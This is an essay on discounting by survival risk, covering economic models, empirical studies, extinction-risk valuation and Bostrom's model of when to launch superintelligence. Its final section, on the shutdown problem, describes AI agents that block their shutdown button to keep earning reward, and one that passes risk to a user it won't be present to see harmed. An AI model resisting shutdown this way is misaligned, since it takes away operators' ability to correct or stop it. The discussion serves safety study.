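Acharya and Balvers (2001), in *Optimal Lifetime Utility When Time Preference Depends on Survival Probabilities*, consider an agent that wants only a long life. Consumption helps it only by keeping it healthy, which lowers its hazard. The agent prefers to consume early because a meal today protects all of its expected remaining life, while a meal next year protects only the part after that. If food benefits health equally at every age, the agent's discount rate is 1 divided by its expected remaining life. Acharya and Balvers suggest that a hunter-gatherer who had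 survived early childhood could expect another 30 to 35 years, which gives a rate of about 3 percent a year. In the simplest case, where consumption is constant and health doesn't depend on age, the discount rate equals the hazard, as it does for B.

In this model, a wish to survive is enough to make an agent look impatient. It can also keep the poor in poverty. An agent that can afford less food has a shorter life expectancy, so it discounts the future more, spends its savings sooner and becomes poorer still.

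### Legacies

If B cares about its children's benefits as much as its own, it should pass up 10 units now so that its children receive 20 in 100 steps, because they will receive the 20 units whether or not B survives. A would take the 10 even if it cared about its children just as much, because it discounts the 20 units for arriving later and values them at 7.3. B therefore acts impatiently for itself but patiently for its children, while A uses the same discount rate for both.

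Legacies also change how B saves. Suppose B can't buy annuities, but its children will inherit whatever it hasn't spent and will put the money to as good a use as B would have. Its saving condition is then:

u′(c₁) = (1 + r) × [(1 − h) × u′(c₂) + h × u′(c₂)] = (1 + r) × u′(c₂)

The first term in the brackets is the benefit if B survives, and the second is the benefit to its children if it dies. Adding them removes the hazard from the condition, as fair annuities did. If B cared only half as much about its children as about itself, half the hazard would remain, and it would discount at 0.5 percent per step. A person with a high risk of death may therefore save a lot because she cares about her heirs.

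A legacy is still worthless if nobody is left to receive it, so if B's society has a 0.1 percent risk of extinction per step, B should discount its children's benefits by that amount, as the planner in the previous section did. B's motive for self-preservation also depends on who receives the benefits. B gains nothing by prolonging its life for a legacy that will arrive anyway, unless it can add to the legacy by surviving.

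### Asking people about money and survival

People presumably discount the future both because they might not survive to see it and because they are impatient. If survival discounting explains part of their behaviour, those who face a higher risk of death should act less patiently. *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), a theoretical study, predicts this for people aged 60. In its model, those who think they are most likely to die at about 60 work less and consume more than those who think they are most likely to die at about 80.

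Chao, Szrek and colleagues (2009) looked for such a link in *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, a study of 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, where AIDS had made early death common. Most owned or had owned small businesses. They made nine hypothetical choices, such as between 54 rand today and 80 rand in 30 days, and estimated their own chance of living another year. The last column of the table shows the daily hazard that each estimate implies.

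| Stated chance of living another year | People | Average discount rate per day | Implied hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 36 | 6.3% | 0.14% or more |
| 70–80% | 48 | 2.9% | 0.06–0.10% |
| 90% | 24 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 100% | 67 | 4.4% | 0% |

People with poor survival prospects discounted more than those in the middle, as survival discounting predicts. But people who were certain they would survive also discounted heavily, and Chao and colleagues have no explanation for this. This U-shaped relationship remained after they controlled for age, health, education and area, and discount rates were lowest among people who put their chance of survival at about 80 percent. Physical health showed a similar pattern, while age had no significant effect.

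The discount rates are also far too high for mortality to explain directly. Someone who puts her chance of living another year at 90 percent should discount by about 0.03 percent a day if survival is her only reason, but people who gave that estimate discounted at about 60 times that rate. Most of their discounting must have had other causes, such as impatience or an urgent need for cash. Chao and colleagues note that very sick people may need money for medical care or may be unable to work.

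A survey like this can't separate hazard from impatience. Frail people may discount more because they expect to die sooner, but impatient people may also be less healthy because they take worse care of themselves. The University of Gothenburg's *Greater chance for patient individuals to live longer* describes a long-term study that supports the second possibility.

Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026), in *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, reduce this problem by using official life tables instead of people's own estimates, because one person's habits don't affect the average life expectancy for her age, sex and country. They measure patience in about 80,000 people in 76 countries by combining hypothetical choices about money with people's descriptions of themselves. They test whether differences in patience between age groups match differences in remaining years of life, comparing, for example,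 the gap between 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds in the United States with the same gap in South Africa.

Sunde and colleagues found that ten more years of life expectancy was associated with an increase in patience of 16.3 percent of a standard deviation. The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for education, income and mathematical ability. Life expectancy had no significant link with attitudes to risk, altruism or trust, so it is less likely to be merely a proxy for some general difference between populations. Once they accounted for life expectancy, patience rose with age and then fell, instead of falling throughout life.

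Sunde and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their simulations suggest that part of the link may arise because patient people are more likely to survive. Even if longer lives do cause patience, the study can't show whether people discount less because they are more likely to collect later rewards or because growing up expecting a long life changes their attitude to waiting. The patience scale also has no units of time, so one can't check whether the effect is as large as survival discounting predicts.

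### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war could shorten everyone's life at once, and the economist Joel Slemrod studied whether fear of it reduced saving. Slemrod (1986) tested whether Americans had saved less when nuclear war seemed closer, measuring the threat partly by the "doomsday clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. With other influences on saving held constant, a 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the net private saving rate.

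Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, found the same pattern among individuals, using American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after controls for demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, found that these expectations had a significant negative effect on American saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

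Gallup polls at the end of 1983 found that 52 percent of Americans thought there was at least a 50 percent chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29 percent. A 50 percent chance over ten years is equivalent to a hazard of 6.7 percent a year, far above the ordinary death rate for adults of working age.

But nuclear war could destroy a person's savings without killing her. If she expects to survive but lose her money, she has a good reason to spend it now. The studies of saving can't separate this reason from an expectation of dying. The comparison between countries is also weak on its own, because the 19 countries differ in many ways that could affect both saving and fear. The individual surveys are more convincing, though anxious people might save less for reasons that the controls miss.

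### An earthquake that made people spend

Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, studied the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, central Italy. A Bank of Italy survey had asked the same households about their patience, spending and wealth before and after the earthquake. They compared households that felt the earthquake but suffered no damage with households at similar distances from the epicentre that felt no shaking. Seismic waves spread unevenly through the varied local geology, so which households felt them was close to random.

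The shaken households gave less patient answers. Those with enough savings to have a choice also raised their spending on everyday goods and services by 11 percent relative to the other group, or about 175 euros a month. They paid for this out of their savings and were still spending more three years later.

Molnar and colleagues use the rise in spending to rule out a shortage of money. People who become poorer tend to answer such questions less patiently, but they spend less, whereas people who become more impatient spend more. The rise in spending can't rule out a higher perceived hazard, because a household that feared another earthquake would also spend more. A lower chance of survival has the same effect on B's saving condition as greater impatience has on A's.

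Using Italian life tables, Molnar and colleagues calculated that a 40-year-old would have to fear losing half of her expected remaining life for survival alone to explain the change in patience. The households also didn't buy more disaster insurance, which they might have done if they had become more worried about earthquakes. The change in patience was strongest among elderly and less healthy people, so Molnar and colleagues attribute it to psychological stress.

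This is good evidence that exposure to danger can change impatience itself. But the calculation assumes that people respond to mortality in the usual way. In Bommier's model, risk aversion multiplies the effect of the hazard, so a smaller loss of life expectancy could produce the same change. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate.

### Carriers of Huntington's disease

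The cleanest evidence that the hazard matters comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of the nervous system that shortens life. Each child of an affected parent has a one-half chance of inheriting the mutation. Because chance alone decides which children inherit it, carriers and non-carriers from these families should be equally impatient to begin with.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, found that people with the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10 percent shorter life expectancy went with a roughly 10 percent lower rate of attendance. Survival discounting would lead people to act this way, because education has a cost now and raises earnings only later.

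We can't infer from the elasticity how impatient these people are. By the formula u/(δ + h), a 10 percent shorter life makes a lasting benefit worth 10 percent less to someone with no impatience, but only about 5 percent less to someone whose impatience is as large as her hazard. The effect on attendance also depends on how many people were undecided about college, because if many were, even a small fall in the value of a degree could keep a large number of them away. Bad health news may also cause stress, which could increase impatience, as it seems to have done after the earthquake. Early symptoms might also make studying harder.

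The Huntington's study can show that a higher hazard changes behaviour, but not how much discounting would remain if the hazard were zero. Researchers could test this more directly by offering people the same delayed sum in two forms, one paid only if they are alive to collect it and one that goes to their family instead if they have died. Someone who cares about her family as much as herself, and who discounts only because she might die, would discount only the first sum, whereas someone who is merely impatient would discount both equally.

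## What happens as the hazard approaches zero

A patient agent discounts less as its hazard falls, and at a hazard of zero it would not discount at all. The table shows this decline for hazards that are constant over time.

| Hazard per step | Expected remaining steps | Delay that halves a benefit's weight | Value now of 20 units in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 steps | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 steps | 7.3 |
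| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 steps | 18.1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6,931 steps | 19.8 |

The expected number of steps is 1/h and the halving delay is about 0.69/h, so both grow roughly tenfold when the hazard h falls to a tenth of its value. The value of a single dated benefit approaches a limit, in this case 20, while the value of an endless stream keeps growing in proportion to the agent's expected life. The agent's choices may still converge even though the value of the stream does not.

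### When the best policy stops changing

The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Because a fixed hazard works like a discount factor, the same policy is optimal for every hazard close enough to zero.

In the earlier example, a machine could stay at a site that yields 1 unit per step, or spend one step moving to a site that yields 1.2. If the hazard per step is h, staying is worth 1/h and moving is worth 1.2 × (1 − h)/h. Moving is better whenever the hazard is below one sixth, so the machine moves whether the hazard is 10 percent or one in a billion.

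Blackwell's result holds because the value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in h. Two such curves either coincide or cross finitely many times, so they don't cross below some positive hazard. Because there are finitely many policies, the order of all of them stays fixed once the hazard is small enough.

The best policy at very low hazards also has the highest long-run average reward. We can rewrite the value of moving as 1.2/h − 1.2, where the first term is the average reward per step times the expected number of steps, and the second is the one-off loss from moving. As the hazard falls, the first term grows without limit while the second stays the same, so a policy with a lower average reward must have a lower value once the hazard is low enough.

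Comparing long-run averages can miss waste that Blackwell's criterion rules out. If the machine took two steps to move when it could have taken one, it would still average 1.2 units per step in the long run, but it would lose about 1.2 units in total because of the extra step.

How low the hazard must be depends on the problem. If the better site yielded just 1.01 units and were ten steps away, the machine should move only at hazards below about 0.1 percent.

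In problems with infinitely many states, the best choice may keep changing as the hazard approaches zero. Suppose a machine can prepare for any number of steps, earning nothing, and after n steps it will earn 2 − 1/n units per step for as long as it survives. At a hazard of 1 percent it should prepare for 7 steps, and at 0.01 percent for 71. With no hazard, one more step of preparation would always eventually gain more than it lost, so a machine that followed this reasoning would prepare forever and earn nothing.

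### When the hazard falls over time

An agent's hazard can also fall as the agent gets older. If the agent receives one unit per step, its expected total is its expected lifetime, the area under its survival function. This is finite only if the hazard doesn't fall too fast.

Suppose that from age 1 onwards the hazard at age t is a/t, where a is a constant. The hazards between ages 1 and t add up to a × ln t, so the chance of surviving them is e^(−a ln t), or t^(−a). The area under this curve is 1/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. When a is greater than 1, an agent that has reached age t can expect to live for another t/(a − 1).

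| a | Chance of reaching twice its present age | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | Half its present age |
| 2 | 25% | Equal to its present age |
| 1.1 | 47% | Ten times its present age |
| 1 | 50% | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 71% | Infinite |

The finite rows of the table are cases of Lindy's law, the observation that the longer things such as technologies have lasted, the longer they tend to keep lasting. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies the law to signals from technology on other worlds. It shows that if expected remaining life is proportional to age, the probability of a lifetime L falls as a power of L with an exponent above 2, which is equivalent to a > 1.

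Sozou's hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt), lies on the borderline because its expected hazard approaches 1/t, so a is 1. If k is 1 percent a year, a benefit of one unit a year has an expected total of 240 units over the first 1,000 years and 921 over the first million. The total keeps growing, though very slowly. The agent's expected lifetime is infinite, even though the agent is certain to end at some point.

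A hazard that falls faster can give the agent a chance of lasting forever. If the hazard starts at 1 percent per step and halves every 100 steps, that chance is 24 percent. Any such chance, however small, makes the expected total infinite. If the chance is one in a million, the survival function never drops below that, so every million steps add at least one unit to the expected total.

The problem of ranking infinite streams then returns. For example, a policy that gives the agent a 99 percent chance of lasting forever has the same infinite expected total as one that gives it a 1 percent chance. The overtaking criterion can rank these two if we apply it to expected running totals, but it still can't rank every pair.

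If benefits have an upper limit, any positive rate of pure time preference keeps their total finite, even for an immortal. Survival discounting does so only if the agent's expected lifetime is finite, which is an assumption about the world, not about the agent's values. Knowing that humanity will die out is therefore not enough to escape the theorems of Koopmans and Diamond, so Chichilnisky and colleagues also require a finite expected number of people.

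The assumption is hard to check, since an agent with a = 1.1 has almost the same chance of doubling its age as one with a = 1. Averaging over the cases doesn't help an agent that is unsure which one it is in, because its overall expected total is infinite if it gives any nonzero probability to a case with an infinite expected lifetime.

### One-time and lasting cuts in extinction risk

The value of reducing extinction risk now also depends on whether the hazard will fall. Toby Ord set out a simple model of this value in *The Precipice*, and the philosopher David Thorstad later used it to challenge the view that reducing the risk has astronomical value. In the model, every century is equally valuable if humanity is alive to see it, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing after extinction has value.

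If humanity reaches the next century, it can expect 1/r centuries from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting there by f × r. The cut is therefore worth

f × r × (1/r) = f centuries of value

The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If the risk is one in six per century, halving it for this century adds 8.3 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 6 centuries. If the risk is 1 percent, halving it adds only 0.5 points, but the future is worth 100 centuries. The gain is half a century in both cases. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century, just as an agent in the earlier example gained one unit from a single safe step.

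A century of life for everyone on Earth is worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount. Thorstad's argument is uncomfortable for people who want large efforts to prevent extinction because they think the risk is high. If the risk stays that high, there is not much future to save. The higher they think the risk is, the less they should value a cut of fixed size, since a cut of one percentage point is worth a whole century when the risk is 1 percent but only about 0.06 of a century when it is one in six.

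Lasting cuts, by contrast, are worth more the lower the risk already is, as the formula u/(δ + h) implies and *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* points out. Permanently halving a risk of 50 percent per century adds two expected centuries, while halving a risk of 1 percent adds 100. The essay therefore favours work with a chance of permanent effects, such as reforming institutions, but it describes itself as a conversation-starter that depends on many assumptions.

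A one-time cut in risk can be worth as much as a lasting one if the danger is about to pass anyway. Ord thinks the danger may be about to pass, a view others call the *time of perils* hypothesis. The table shows the gain from halving Ord's one-in-six risk, treated here as a risk of extinction, for this century only. It assumes that the danger lasts for a given number of centuries and that the risk then drops for good.

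| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Gain if the later risk is 1% per century | Gain if the later risk is 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 centuries | 83 centuries |
| 2 | 7.0 | 70 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 40 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period, so the gain is no larger than under a constant risk. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, astronomical value requires a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries, a later risk below 1 percent per century, and centuries that grow more valuable over time. Thorstad considers three arguments for expecting this and finds none convincing.

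Growing value can matter as much as falling risk. Suppose the risk is a constant one in six per century. If every century has the same value, halving the first century's risk is worth half of that century's value. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the same reduction is worth 3.5 times the first century's value. If each century is worth 20 percent more than the one before, growth exactly cancels the risk, and the expected total is infinite. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on value growing slowly as well as on risk persisting.

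His critics reply that a permanently high risk is hard to believe. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates what the Stern Review's hazard of 0.1 percent a year would imply if it never changed. Humanity would have a 99.3 percent chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. *The discount rate is not zero* cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's point that any positive rate, however low, eventually outweighs everything else. In an online discussion of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader thought it absurd that a risk of 0.01 percent per century should rule out surviving for ten billion years. The reader argued that engineers routinely reduce the failure rates of aircraft and computers by huge factors, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to destroy than an aeroplane.

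The comparison with aircraft is weak, because engineers learn from crashes and nobody can learn from extinction. A better reply is that future risk is uncertain, and *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"* argues for giving some real probability to the risk falling to about zero for good. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk drops to 0.1 percent after this century, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at one in six. Halving this century's risk is then worth 8.8 centuries on average, about 18 times as much as if the risk were sure to stay high. As with any unknown hazard, nearly all of the long-run value comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. To keep the value small, Thorstad needs the time of perils hypothesis to be very improbable, not merely unproven.

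Taken further, though, this reply has an implausible implication. If someone gives any positive probability to the risk falling to zero, the expected value of the future is infinite. So is the value of any action that makes zero risk slightly more likely, regardless of the size of that probability or the cost of the action.

### When existing people should want superintelligence

A fall in individual mortality raises similar questions about how long to wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want developers to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A launch might kill everyone, but a successful one might lead to medicine that reduces mortality to almost zero. He compares launching to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

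In the basic model, people now face a mortality hazard of 2.5 percent a year, so they have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, their hazard falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and their average rises to 1,400 years. The model counts only the life-years of people who already exist. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer life on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, that chance must be below 33 percent.

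Waiting can be better than either option because safety research reduces the danger. Let p₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let this chance fall at a continuous rate r. If m₀ is the hazard before a successful launch and m₁ the hazard after it, a person's expected remaining life with a launch at time t is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years of life that follow. Each extra year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 percent of people die during that year. The best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining danger each year, that threshold is 18.6 percent, whatever the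 initial risk.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait if the risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

(The paper's table mistakenly gives 14.3 years for the bottom left entry. The formula confirms a reader's correction.) In the middle row, waiting 9.4 years raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910, although a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

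Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. Nobody knows how fast it would fall. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another model of when to pause AI development, each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, or about 65 percent a year. That figure was chosen to make the model fit a particular outcome, not measured directly. If the chance of catastrophe in Bostrom's model fell that fast from 50 percent, the best wait would be about three years.

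Bostrom keeps mortality and pure time preference separate, and in the basic model impatience makes people want to wait longer. Launching early risks the next few decades to gain centuries that an impatient person discounts heavily. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a successful launch raises the discounted length of life only from 18 years to 33, instead of from 40 to 1,400. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, discounting moves the best launch date from today to 29 years from now. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatience can make people want to launch sooner, because waiting postpones the better life.

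### How a fall in mortality changes the wait

People would have less reason to hurry if they were less likely to die before the launch. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to different mortality rates, assuming zero pure time preference, a starting risk of 50 percent, and safety research that removes 10 percent of the risk each year.

| Expected remaining life without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
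|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 80 years | 15 years | 10% |
| 200 years | 24 years | 3.9% |
| 400 years | 32 years | 1.7% |

The table also shows why people of different ages might disagree. Someone with 20 years left would want a launch within five years even at a risk that someone with 80 years left should refuse.

The best launch date can change before mortality falls, if people expect it to fall. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then expose them to about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

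Once people are nearly safe from death, their discount rate has more effect than their mortality on how long they are willing to wait to launch superintelligence. In a fuller version of the model, people discount at 3 percent a year and gain less from each extra year of an already long life, and safety research goes fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. In one scenario with a starting risk of 80 percent, people should wait 6.3 years before launching that system. If mortality doubles when the system becomes available, the wait shrinks to 2.6 years. If mortality instead falls at once to the level superintelligence would have brought, the wait grows to 18 years, or 34 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

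### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that people value long life as much as the model assumes. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. The paper also does not mention consent, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

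Even a modest concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the optimal wait. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their expected remaining life would drop from about 1,120 years to 1,008, but by the model's formula the chance of extinction would drop from 19 to 6 percent. The date that is best for existing people is therefore a poor guide for anyone who also cares about others, since waiting somewhat longer reduces existing people's life expectancy relatively little.

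A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would weigh the launch risk against the risk of extinction from other causes during the wait. Individual deaths would not affect the decision, because they would not reduce the chance that humanity reaches a safe future. If the risk from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, as in the Stern Review, and a successful launch removes it, then a planner facing a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year should wait until it is below 1 percent. This takes about 38 years, four times as long as in Bostrom's model.

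Growiec and Prettner's planner may prefer to forgo the most powerful AI if its extinction risk can't reach zero. Their model also differs from Bostrom's in the benefits it assumes. The main gain is wealth, and the value of a year of life has an upper limit however rich people become. They find that the gain can outweigh the loss from extinction only if that limit is removed. In Bostrom's model the gain is mostly extra years of life, each of which counts in full in the basic version, so the benefit of success is far larger.

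Running the model again each year would not delay the launch forever if mortality stays constant and safety research keeps to its schedule. Another reader feared that it would, because the model counts only those alive at the time and so might produce a three-year delay every year. But the launch risk falls while people wait, so after one year the model gives a delay of only two more years. Bostrom does see a danger of endless delay if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to want to wait, since each new group could postpone the launch again.

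One reader pointed out that the paper shows how much a medical breakthrough would change the best launch date but never estimates how likely one is. This matters because someone who expects large gains from ordinary medicine within a few decades should want a later launch than the main tables suggest. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. He also said that the paper examines only one part of a plausible ethical view, and that the 97 percent figure shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He thinks that if people could become safe both individually and as a civilisation, even those who count only existing people should favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

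## Whether an AI agent facing shutdown is impatient

An AI agent's operators can switch it off, and the agent may not know when they will. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent at every step, the agent seems to be in the position of Agent B, the patient agent that took 10 units now over 20 units in 100 steps because it might not survive to collect the 20. B discounted only the benefits it had to be alive to receive, so whether an AI agent discounts in the same way depends on what it values and what a shutdown would take away.

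### The training discount and the risk of shutdown

The discount factor γ that developers choose for reinforcement learning need not be related to the risk of shutdown. They use γ during training, whereas the risk of shutdown arises when the system is in use. Developers could train a system with a γ of 0.99 and then run it for years without interruption, or train it with a γ of 1 and switch it off after a week.

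A designer who confuses the two may discount twice. In the framework that Milosevic and colleagues used for their simulated walkers, each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ times the chance of continuing. The table shows the effect on a reward of 20 units that arrives in 50 steps.

| γ | Chance that a training run ends at each step | Value now of 20 units in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
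| 1 | 0% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 12.1 |
| 1 | 1% | 12.1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 7.3 |

A designer who expects a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step might set γ to 0.99 and also make training runs end at random with 1 percent probability at each step. The agent would then learn to choose 10 units of reward now over 20 units in 50 steps, although the expected value of waiting is 12.1 units at the true risk. To count the risk only once, the designer should use either the discount factor or the random endings.

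Using both an ordinary discount factor and a chance of termination isn't always a mistake. Milosevic and colleagues use both, but their chance of termination serves only to discourage excessive force, and they distinguish it from the chance that a physical system fails.

Neither number has to become a preference of the trained system. As Thornley notes in *The Shutdown Problem*, an agent may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, even if they always reward the behaviour they want. If every training task lasts ten steps, a γ of 0.99 reduces the last reward by less than 10 percent, so agents with very different attitudes to a ten-year delay could behave identically throughout training. The discount also applies to the system's own rewards, not to the subject of its work, so a language model trained with a steep discount could still give good advice about saving for retirement.

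### One plantation and three kinds of goal

Suppose an AI agent manages a plantation. It can sell the trees now for 10 units of benefit, or let them grow and sell them in 100 steps for 20. The chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step, and the agent can't affect it. The agent has no pure time preference.

If the agent values only the rewards it receives while running, the risk of shutdown works exactly like a discount. The agent has a 37 percent chance of still running at step 100, so waiting is worth 7.3 units to it and it sells now. It places no value on timber the owners receive after shutdown.

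An agent of this kind can also ignore harm that it won't be there to register. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that tries to maximise a user's satisfaction. Satisfaction stands at 10, the assistant has one answer left to give, and the conversation ends if satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of raising satisfaction by 10 points and a 10 percent chance of lowering it by 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of raising it by 10 and a 5 percent chance of lowering it by 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than 10 points, because the conversation ends at zero. For the assistant, the average gain is therefore 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the detailed one, so it gives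 the detailed answer and the user bears any further loss.

An agent might instead care about the state of the world, such as how much timber the owners end up with. Shutdown ends the agent's influence, but the timber still matters by the agent's standards. If the trees will grow and the owners will harvest them without help, the agent should give the 20 units full weight and wait. If the trees will die unless the agent tends them, waiting is again worth only 7.3 units. This agent therefore discounts only the plans that need its presence, much as B discounted its own income but not its children's.

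A successor that also has the goal of providing the owners with timber can remove even that discount. If the operators are certain to replace the agent with such a successor, and the work continues without interruption, waiting is worth 20 units again. If there is only a 50 percent chance that a successor finishes the job, waiting is worth 13.7 units, which is still enough to justify it. The agent should wait whenever that chance is above about 21 percent.

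Copies help in the same way if their risks are separate. One copy with an independent hazard of 1 percent raises the value of waiting to 12 units, since the trees die only if both agents end too soon. If the operators would switch off every copy at once, a copy adds nothing, just as an annuity fund can't protect anyone from extinction. A successor with different goals may not help either. For an agent that cares about the world, the relevant hazard is the chance that nothing sharing its goals will be there to do the work. Retraining could cause this without switching anything off.

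Many agents will have several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival might help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. An agent that gave enough weight to its operators' wishes could regard a shutdown they wanted as no loss, even if it left work unfinished.

Thornley proposes a third kind of agent, which has no preference between lives of different lengths. It is harder to work out whether this agent would sell the plantation now or wait. Selling now gives 10 units however long the agent lasts, while waiting gives 20 if it lasts to step 100 and none if it ends before then. Neither choice is better for every possible length of life, and Thornley's agent may not base its choice on which length is more likely.

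| What the agent values | What happens to the trees after a shutdown | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it receives while running | Makes no difference | 7.3 | Sell now |
| The owners' timber | They die | 7.3 | Sell now |
| The owners' timber | A successor saves them half the time | 13.7 | Wait |
| The owners' timber | They keep growing | 20 | Wait |
| Outcomes, but only between lives of equal length | Makes no difference | 0 or 20, depending on length of life | Not settled |

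None of these agents has any pure time preference, even if it sells the trees early.

### Thornley's agent and the length of its life

Thornley wants agents that do useful work and leave their operators free to shut them down. But an agent with ordinary preferences will usually care how long it runs. For example, an agent that makes money might prefer a long life in which it earns 2 dollars to an equally long life in which it earns 1. If it is indifferent between some shorter life and the 1-dollar life, it must prefer the 2-dollar life to the shorter one. If it is instead indifferent between the shorter life and the 2-dollar life, it must prefer the shorter life to the 1-dollar one. Either way, it sometimes has a reason to make its life longer or shorter.

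The argument assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills will prefer whichever one gains a fourth. Thornley observes that people's preferences aren't always complete. A person might have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, and still have none if one of the salaries went up by a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and proposes training agents to have one between any two lives of different lengths. The agents would still have preferences between lives of the same length, so they could prefer earning more to earning less.

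When outcomes are uncertain, the agent needs a further principle, which Thornley calls Timestep Dominance. The agent compares two actions separately for each possible shutdown time. If one action is at least as good in every case and better in at least one, the agent prefers it.

In Thornley's example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 1 unit in the first step and has a 10 percent chance of running for a second step and earning 2 more. If it blocks the button, it earns nothing in the first step but has a 90 percent chance of earning 2 in the second.

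| Action | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that values what it receives while running will block the shutdown button, because it expects 1.8 units from blocking and 1.2 from leaving the button alone. Thornley's agent will leave the button alone, because doing so earns it 1 unit more whether it runs for one step or two. It doesn't treat the rise from 10 to 90 percent in the chance of a second step as a reason to block. An agent that cares only about the total earned would also leave the button alone if it expected a successor to earn the 2 units in its place, since the total would then be 3 units, compared with 2 from blocking.

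Thornley expects this to generalise, because resisting shutdown always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its work. One exception is an agent that prevents shutdown by accident, for example by putting a lemonade stand on top of the button because that is the best place to sell lemonade.

Thornley would train such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, which should lead them to choose between lengths at random. It is unclear how much less useful this would make them. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem considerably reduce an agent's performance.

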